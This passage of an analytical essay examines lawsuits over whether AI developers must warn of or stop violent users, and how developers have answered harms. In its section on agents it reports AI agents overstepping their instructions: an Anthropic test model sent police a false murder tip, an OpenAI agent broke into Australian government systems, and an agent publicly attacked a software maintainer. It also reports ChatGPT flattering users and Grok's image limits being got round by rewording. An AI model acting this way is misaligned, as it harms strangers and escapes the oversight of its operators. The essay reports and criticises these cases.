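OpenAI's better argument is that its reviewers, like the campus police in *Tarasoff*, had no real relationship with the dangerous person. They could have phoned the police, but only the chatbot had talked to her, for months, and it couldn't phone anyone. Stacey therefore has to attribute both the chatbot's conversations and the reviewers' ability to call the police to OpenAI. That seems fair, because OpenAI built the chatbot and employed the reviewers. But no earlier case about therapists required this step, since a therapist both talks to the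 patient and can call the police.

The claimants could also rely on the continuing-risk rule if they can show that ChatGPT made Van Rootselaar more dangerous. They would then need no comparison with therapy. This argument would also weaken OpenAI's point that it had closed her account, because doing so doesn't undo any effect the earlier conversations had.

OpenAI also argues that her later messages showed little sign of an attack. It told the court that her use of ChatGPT fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, Infobae reports. The province and the school district count more than 29,000 messages in the full record. The two sides may be counting different things, but OpenAI's claim that the school was never mentioned covers only the messages it searched.

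The fall in use proves little, because she could have lost interest or could have finished asking and started preparing. The lack of any mention of the school is a stronger point. California's courts have been reluctant to require warnings when nobody could identify the victims, and apparently even a perfect reader of the logs couldn't have identified the school. Still, the claimants say OpenAI should have told the police, not the school. If a user talks about attacking a mall, warning the mall wouldn't protect a school somewhere else, but a police visit to the user might protect both.

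Even if the court accepts that there was a duty, the claimants still have to prove that a report in June would have prevented an attack in February. Officers might have spoken to the family and checked whether there were guns in the house. They might also have found that the teenager had committed no crime and left, as the Berkeley police did with Poddar. The police would have had eight months to act, but the effect of a single visit could have faded before the attack. Evidence about how the RCMP handles such reports may matter as much as anything in OpenAI's files.

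### The unsealing order and the December hearing

OpenAI asked the court to keep the chat records secret, citing the police investigation, an American statute protecting stored electronic communications and British Columbia's privacy law. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December. She noted that the RCMP hadn't asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it, and found that OpenAI hadn't shown the statute applied to ChatGPT, as CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. A blanket seal was also hard to justify because the press had already published many of the messages.

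She allowed the parties to black out practical instructions for making explosives and other weapons, as well as a name in the province's complaint. The claimants also wanted to black out possible sexual content involving a minor, but she refused. In her view, a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems and allegedly asked it for violent sexual fantasies.

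The parties must publicly file the complaints, with most redactions removed, on 8 December. The complete logs will take longer because the lawyers have a week from the order to discuss redactions and another two weeks to file a joint motion about them, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

The order decides only which records the public may read. It shows that Corley sees the cases as partly about ChatGPT's answers, which is awkward for OpenAI because it would prefer to argue about whether it was required to make a phone call. But she wrote that ChatGPT "allegedly" gave those answers, and she would have had to unseal the records even if she thought the claims were hopeless.

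The hearing on 17 December won't decide whether there was a duty either. It is about OpenAI's request, made in September, to have the cases heard in British Columbia. The claimants replied on 5 November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California, and that the province's rules on wrongful death would leave some families with very little compensation. (Corley was also due to hear a request by Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, to open the records, but her order made that unnecessary.)

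Where the case is heard could affect more than the amount of money at stake. A Canadian court would have no reason to give OpenAI First Amendment protection, one of its main defences in California. It would also probably treat *Tarasoff* as less binding. If Corley grants the request, the most closely watched test of an AI company's duty to warn might do little to clarify American law.

### What counts as a warning

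Lawyers have brought similar claims over other deaths and injuries, and the company had a different kind of notice in each case. The middle columns of this table contain mostly allegations.

| Case | Notice the company had | What it could have done | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Staff read violent messages and banned the user (admitted) | Tell the police; keep her from returning | Duty to protect strangers from a known user |
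| *Doe v. OpenAI* | A plea from the victim; an earlier review of the user's account | Suspend the account again; answer the victim | Negligence towards a known victim |
| *Gavalas v. Google* | 38 automated flags in five weeks | Have a person look; restrict the account | Whether flags amount to knowledge |
| Florida State University | The conversations themselves | Recognise the pattern and stop helping | What the company should have known; defective design |
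| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Repeated automated flags | End the conversations; involve someone who could help | Ordinary care for a user |

In *Doe*, a woman alleges that a former partner used ChatGPT to stalk and harass her, that OpenAI reviewed his account and restored it, and that she wrote to the company to ask for help. If so, OpenAI didn't need to predict who might be in danger, because she had told it. Restoring an account is also harder to call an omission than failing to phone the police, since OpenAI would have considered whether he was dangerous and then restored his access.

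OpenAI could fairly say that it can't close an account whenever somebody complains, since an abusive man could just as easily report the woman he is stalking. But unlike a phone company, OpenAI has the messages, and a reviewer could compare them with the complainant's story in an afternoon. A victim's complaint is surely enough reason to do that, even if it might not be enough to justify a ban.

In *Gavalas*, a case described by Lior, a father says Google flagged his son's account 38 times before the son killed himself. Google has said its chatbot, Gemini, told the man it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. The case could test whether a developer does enough by repeating the same mild intervention when it evidently isn't working.

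The significance of 38 flags on one account in five weeks depends on what triggers a flag. Random errors would almost never produce that many, but a novelist writing about a murder would trigger the same filter every evening. A high count is therefore evidence that a user keeps returning to a subject, not that he means to act on it. A person could usually tell the difference by reading some of the conversations, and it's hard to think of a good reason not to have someone do this by the tenth flag.

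The Florida State University case has the weakest evidence of notice. A gunman killed two people on campus in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, says the accused man had discussed his plans with ChatGPT, which either "failed to connect the dots" or had never been designed to recognise a threat. She also alleges that it told him a shooting would get more attention if children were among the victims. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that families and survivors have since amended their complaints, and that in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too.

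The fairer test of what OpenAI knew is what a reasonable system of checks would have found. Its servers held every word of the conversations, but counting that as knowledge would mean the company knows everything its users have ever typed. Under the fairer test, the alleged question about how to get attention for a shooting would matter far more than scattered questions about guns, because there are very few innocent reasons to ask it.

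Much of Joshi's complaint is about careless release, since a chatbot that was never designed to recognise threats was defective from the start. To argue that OpenAI failed to intervene, she would need evidence that the company learned before April 2025 that ChatGPT was missing threats of this kind. Complaints about earlier incidents might provide that evidence, even if nobody at the company had heard of the gunman.

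In *Raine*, filed in August 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, a ChatGPT user, took his own life. Their law firm, Edelson PC, says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that OpenAI's own monitoring had repeatedly flagged his messages and that no meaningful intervention followed. OpenAI denies responsibility. It argues that any harm was at least partly caused by Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, including use it couldn't have foreseen.

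Of these cases, this is the one where a duty is easiest to find, because the person at risk was the company's own user. The repeated flags also undermine the defence of unforeseeable misuse, at least for what Adam did after them. That defence might still reduce the damages, but a jury is unlikely to blame a suicidal 16-year-old for how he used a chatbot.

Causation remains difficult to prove. The Raines say that ChatGPT validated their son's most harmful thoughts, and they have the chat logs. They still have to show that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently or if someone had intervened.

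Edelson PC also represents the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. As in Tumbler Ridge, the victim was someone other than the user, but OpenAI would have more trouble blaming the killer's independent choice, because a person acting on delusions is hardly choosing freely.

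### A product, a service or speech

OpenAI has two defences in the Tumbler Ridge cases that would help it in almost any of these lawsuits. One is that ChatGPT is a changing online service and not a product. The other is that the First Amendment protects conversations with ChatGPT, as it does books and video games.

The fullest early ruling on both is in the Florida case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after what she described as an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with a Character.AI chatbot (Payne, 2025). She sued the company, its two founders and Google, and on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed.

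Conway treated the app as a product for claims about how the company built it, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. Garcia's lawyers, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), described the core issue as whether the language model behind the app is a defective product, which is a broader question than the one Conway decided. Conway allowed Garcia to try to prove a defect but did not find that one existed.

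Her distinction between design and expression is easy to apply to an age check but hard to apply to a chatbot's personality. A tendency to agree with users comes from training, so it looks like design. But users encounter it only through the chatbot's sentences, each of which expresses something. If a chatbot tells a deluded man that his neighbours are spying on him, a claimant will call this a design fault and the company will call it expression, and both descriptions are accurate.

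OpenAI would benefit greatly if a judge agreed that ChatGPT is a service, because strict liability for defective products would then normally not apply. Claimants could still argue that OpenAI negligently failed to act, since negligence also covers services. Calling ChatGPT a "dynamic" service may help them make that argument. Unlike a manufacturer, which can say that a machine left its control years ago, a company that stresses how continually its service changes concedes that it could have changed it.

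On free speech, Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output of a language model is speech. She had only declined to dismiss the case on that ground at an early stage, though the title of the law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) makes the ruling sound final. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and points out that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades. AEI, a Washington think tank, stresses that the main rights at issue belonged to users who want to receive what chatbots produce, not to the company. That seems the strongest version of the defence because it doesn't depend on whether a machine can express anything.

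FIRE has a point about the older cases, and courts have been right to stop people from suing novelists and game designers whenever a reader or player does something terrible. But that protection has never been complete. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed families to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. That publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help murderers, whereas OpenAI concedes no such intent.

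Chatbots also differ from books in a way that matters particularly for a duty to intervene. A publisher sells everyone the same book and can't see who is reading it, whereas a chatbot generates a new answer for each user, and the company running it can see what that user asked. If a publisher knew that a customer wanted a chemistry book to poison his wife, and kept answering his questions about it, few people would think the publisher's freedom to publish was at stake.

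The First Amendment defence is weakest against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim doesn't depend on anything ChatGPT said. A court could accept that all of ChatGPT's answers were protected speech and still ask why OpenAI didn't call the police in June 2025. OpenAI might object that a duty to warn would force it to speak, but that reasoning would also invalidate state laws that require doctors and teachers to report suspected child abuse. The widow in the Florida State University case has told the court more broadly that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

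A higher court might have settled some of these questions in *Garcia*, but the case never reached one. Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had contributed to her son's death. Conway's views on products and speech are those of one trial judge at an early stage of a case, and Corley, who sits in another state, is free to reject them.

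## What developers have done when released systems caused harm

While courts work out what developers owed, developers have already undone an update, limited a feature, banned users, called the police and taken models off the internet. Their record suggests how fast a developer can respond once it knows about a harm, and how well each kind of response works. It doesn't prove that they had a duty to act, since companies sometimes do more than they must and sometimes act only because bad press is driving customers away.

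| Incident | Trouble began | Developer knew by | Main response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | Rollback from 28 April | Complaints about the older version continued |
| Grok's sexualised photo edits | Late December 2025 | 3 January 2026 | Block on 15 January | Users found ways round it |
| Tumbler Ridge shooter's account | June 2025 or earlier | June 2025 | Ban, with no report to police before the attack | She opened a second account |
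| Break-in at Medicare's statistics service (internal training) | 18 June 2026 | 11 August | Told the government on 10 September | Apology and new controls |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (internal testing) | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | Told the police on 7 October | No live internet access in internal tests |

### Undoing an update

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update began to reach users on a Thursday, and by Sunday the company could tell from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company didn't want to break anything else.

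Changing the prompt first was sensible because it was quick, though unreliable, and gave OpenAI time for the slower step that was certain to remove the update. OpenAI could take both steps because it ran every copy of the model and had kept the old version.

OpenAI discovered the update's excessive flattery through monitoring after release. A few expert testers had thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for excessive flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. User approval is a poor way to detect this kind of fault, because people who enjoy flattery don't report it.

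The rollback didn't solve the older problem behind the emails to Altman. The complaint in *Doe* describes a man who still relied on GPT-4o in July. When the woman he was allegedly harassing urged him to get professional help, the chatbot rated his mental health at the highest level, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*.

In September 2025 OpenAI began switching some emotionally sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to more cautious models. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 because, it said, only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. The retirement is therefore weak evidence that a developer will withdraw a popular model for safety reasons.

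It's easy to see why the update was withdrawn within days while the model stayed available for months. Undoing the update only gave users back what they had the week before, but withdrawing the model took away something many of them loved. That is a good reason to try a gentler remedy first, but not to leave the fault unfixed.

### Limiting a feature

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photos of real women, and sometimes children, so they appeared undressed or in bikinis. *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people* (Thubron, 2026) cites a report that Grok was producing 6,700 such images an hour.

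Musk evidently knew by 3 January that people were misusing Grok. He warned that day that anyone who made illegal content with it would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, according to Forbes India's *X restricts Grok after explicit deepfake allegations*. X announced a block on such edits for all users on 15 January. If the hourly rate had stayed the same, Grok would have made about 1.9 million images in those twelve days.

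X made a smaller change in between, but it barely helped. Free users could no longer ask for edits in public replies to Grok, but they could still get them through X's website and app or through Grok's own app. When a developer restricts a feature in one place, it also has to check whether people can still use it elsewhere.

The January block was also incomplete. Thubron reports that journalists at The Verge, using free accounts in Britain, could still get Grok to undress images of women, often just by rewording the request. In June an investigation found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The company also has to find and delete existing images, because blocking new ones doesn't remove them.

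X also promised to stop users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing wherever doing so is illegal. The rule depends on the user's location, so it doesn't protect a woman in London from a user who lives somewhere without such a law.

Musk's defence was that Grok makes images only when users ask for them. According to Masnick and Bode, police have arrested several people for making child sexual abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. By July, xAI was suing one of its users and facing legal action from other people. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* that more plaintiffs have since come forward, alleging that Grok made naked images from their childhood photos.

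Punishing users is worthwhile, but it doesn't explain why X took twelve days to block the edits for everyone. Since X blocked them on 15 January, it could presumably have suspended the feature on 3 January while its engineers worked on something better. Being able to suspend it didn't by itself oblige X to do so, but X had a stronger reason to act because it knew by then that its own system was making the images.

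### Banning users and calling the police

Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 where staff reviewed about ten cases to set the threshold for reporting users to the police. The investigations team wanted to report far more often, but the lawyers wanted more privacy for users. The company also worried that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person and their family.

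OpenAI reported a Tennessee student who seemed to be planning a school shooting, but decided not to report a Texas teenager who had spent hours role-playing an attack on his own school. The teenager had uploaded a map of the building and photos of himself holding a gun, and ChatGPT had suggested where to enter. As far as OpenAI's employees know, he hasn't hurt anybody. Some very alarming conversations don't lead to violence, but the decision not to report him could still have been too risky.

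OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for flagging users to police. Global News asked exactly when the company made the change but got no answer, according to its article *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. In its letter to the Canadian government after the shooting, OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Canada's AI minister said he had yet to see a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

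OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that the company's current policy is to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This can apply even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. The most worrying cases receive a fuller investigation, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult ones.

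Van Rootselaar attacked the school about eight months after OpenAI closed her account, a gap hardly anyone would call imminent, yet the company says it would report that account today. So either OpenAI now interprets "imminent" very loosely, or the word doesn't describe what its reviewers do. Dropping it from the rule would make it easier for users to work out what OpenAI might report and for reviewers to be consistent.

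OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). At that pace it would make over 800 a year, more than 25 times the old figure, but the comparison is rough because the old figure comes from unnamed insiders and the number of users has grown. OpenAI hasn't published any earlier totals or disclosed which countries the cases came from, how many involved a threat to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest.

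The company reports far more when the law tells it to. American companies have to report apparent child sexual abuse material on their services to a national clearing house, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. (Part of the difference is technical. Software can match a known image, but it can't tell whether a man means what he types.)

In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in a gym car park. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, two of them with electronic monitoring, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). He had claimed to own several guns, but his lawyer said he had none.

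The other case involved a farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of spending two months discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI's report reached Brazil through the FBI. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released on conditions that included staying away from the boy. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over only his messages and not ChatGPT's replies. Sending the police as little as possible protects privacy, but a threat can look different if the chatbot suggested it or if both sides were plainly writing a story. Experts consulted for *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also stress the need to examine the whole conversation.

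OpenAI cites the Brazilian case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. This referral may have done so, but nobody can know whether either man would have killed anyone. Successful interventions are hard to count because a prevented murder looks much like a threat that was never serious, whereas a failure like Tumbler Ridge is obvious. Any list of known incidents will therefore make referrals look less useful than they are, while examples chosen by a company will make them look more useful.

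OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, though Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to particular figures. The most useful figure would be how often police investigated a referral and found no danger. The company's record of candour isn't encouraging, since its April statement on violence and community safety didn't mention Tumbler Ridge.

Developers can ban users more easily than they can stop them from coming back. When OpenAI bans a violent user, its current policy is to ban the user's other accounts too and try to detect new ones, but it hasn't published how often this works. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that came back after earlier action against it, and other groups that seemed to use several companies' models. In February 2026 the company banned accounts linked to romance scams and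 a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). The people using those accounts were already combining ChatGPT with other tools, so losing it may only have slowed them down. Stricter identity checks would make it harder to return, but everyone else would have to hand over more personal information.

OpenAI treats suicidal users differently. Mint's *Think twice before typing!* reports that in 2025 OpenAI said it didn't refer them to the police, out of respect for their privacy, but had ChatGPT direct them to crisis services. It has since begun to notify parents when a teenager whose account is linked to theirs seems to be in acute distress. In April it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, much as Lior recommends.

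### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Anthropic described several incidents with agents in a report of 9 October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. None of them involved a customer, so, like OpenAI's break-ins, they are relevant to released systems only by analogy.

In one case, Anthropic set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Late on 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and sent a message claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The site marked the message as spam, and no detective received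 it.

AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the fake tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. Most of the delay came before anybody at Anthropic knew about the tip, so a rule requiring prompt notification wouldn't have helped much without better monitoring.

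OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare statistics service and another 30 to tell the government, going by the dates in Kommersant's *OpenAI извинилась за взлом сайтов правительства Австралии* (2026). The second delay is harder to excuse. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged it should have notified the government more promptly.

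On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, found that Claude might have got into outside systems, and halted all such tests the same day. The earliest incident dated from April, so noticing the problem took much longer than stopping the tests.

Both companies then tightened their controls. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it could show that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also changed its training and notified every government agency involved, according to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. OpenAI introduced an automated monitor, and staff must check each alarm within 30 minutes or the model's work stops. OpenAI also offered to pay for better cyber defences in Australia, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian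 government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*.

The 30-minute rule is a good idea because it stops the agent when nobody reads an alarm. It would be harder to apply after release. A developer with millions of customers would need many reviewers, or false alarms would keep interrupting legitimate work. It also couldn't cut off internet access as readily when customers are paying for browsing. However, Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests without the misuse filters and monitoring it adds to released models, so the same behaviour might be rarer or easier to catch when customers use them.

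In February 2026, a publicly available agent harmed a stranger. Somebody had set it up with OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer, and it offered code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the code, the agent looked into his background and published a blog post attacking him by name. Its anonymous operator later told him that the agent switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. Even a developer that watched its own model closely might have noticed only someone drafting an angry blog post. The operator was best placed to intervene but had mostly left the agent alone.

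In September a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026). Nobody has confirmed the story, so it is weak evidence.

### Recalling robotaxis and withdrawing open weights

A developer that controls every copy of a system can take them all out of use, as Cruise, a General Motors company, did with its driverless taxis in 2023. That October, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide on 26 October, more than three weeks after the crash and two days after California suspended its permits. It then recalled 950 cars to change their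 software.

A company can also stop part of a service. Waymo responded to problems in 2026 by pausing its freeway rides and issuing recalls, which for connected cars can be mostly software updates. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is turning off a feature such as photo editing.

The Cruise case also shows the risk of relying on companies' own accounts. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal investigators and later admitted that the report was false. The investigators could check the report against video of the crash, but outsiders usually can't check a chatbot company's account of an incident unless a user has saved the conversation or a court orders the company to produce it.

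Developers cannot recall open weights once they have been downloaded. In April 2024 a research team at Microsoft published a language model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later, explaining that it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the weights, and they put copies back online, as the model's licence allowed.

Datasets are just as hard to recall. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of links to nearly six billion captioned images, included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the German non-profit that had published the list, withdrew it at once and released a cleaned version eight months later. But companies had already trained image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, on data from the original list. The company Runway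 removed that model from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, though copies remained available from other accounts.

These withdrawals still did some good, because newcomers looking for the dataset now find the cleaned version first. Thiel also reported the links to child protection organisations, which could ask the websites hosting the images to delete them. Once an image was deleted, its link stopped working even in old copies of the list that LAION couldn't reach. Model weights can't be disabled this way because they don't depend on anything hosted elsewhere.

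### Harm that interventions cause

Intervening can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a medical appointment. Google's software flagged the photos as child sexual abuse and the company closed his account, so he lost his email, phone number and family photos. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, cited similar cases when he predicted that OpenAI's stricter reporting would lead to more wrongful flags.

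OpenAI lets banned users appeal, which is the least it should do. An appeal works only if the person deciding it can consider new evidence, such as a letter from the police, and it comes too late for someone the police have already visited. An appeal can also wrongly restore an account. In *Doe*, a member of OpenAI's safety staff allegedly restored the man's account a day after its suspension, although his conversations had titles such as "Violence list expansion".

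Broad restrictions affect more people but do less harm to each. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when nothing suggests that they mean harm (Engadget, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). A teenager who hunts with her parents might not get a useful answer about how to store a rifle. That loss seems acceptable if the restriction stops even a few attacks, but it may not stop any, because teenagers can look for the same information in many other places.

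Losing a whole model can be worse. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, and some users described this as a bereavement. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much the model meant to people, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o for good in February 2026. Many users were still upset, but they had time to save their conversations and say goodbye.
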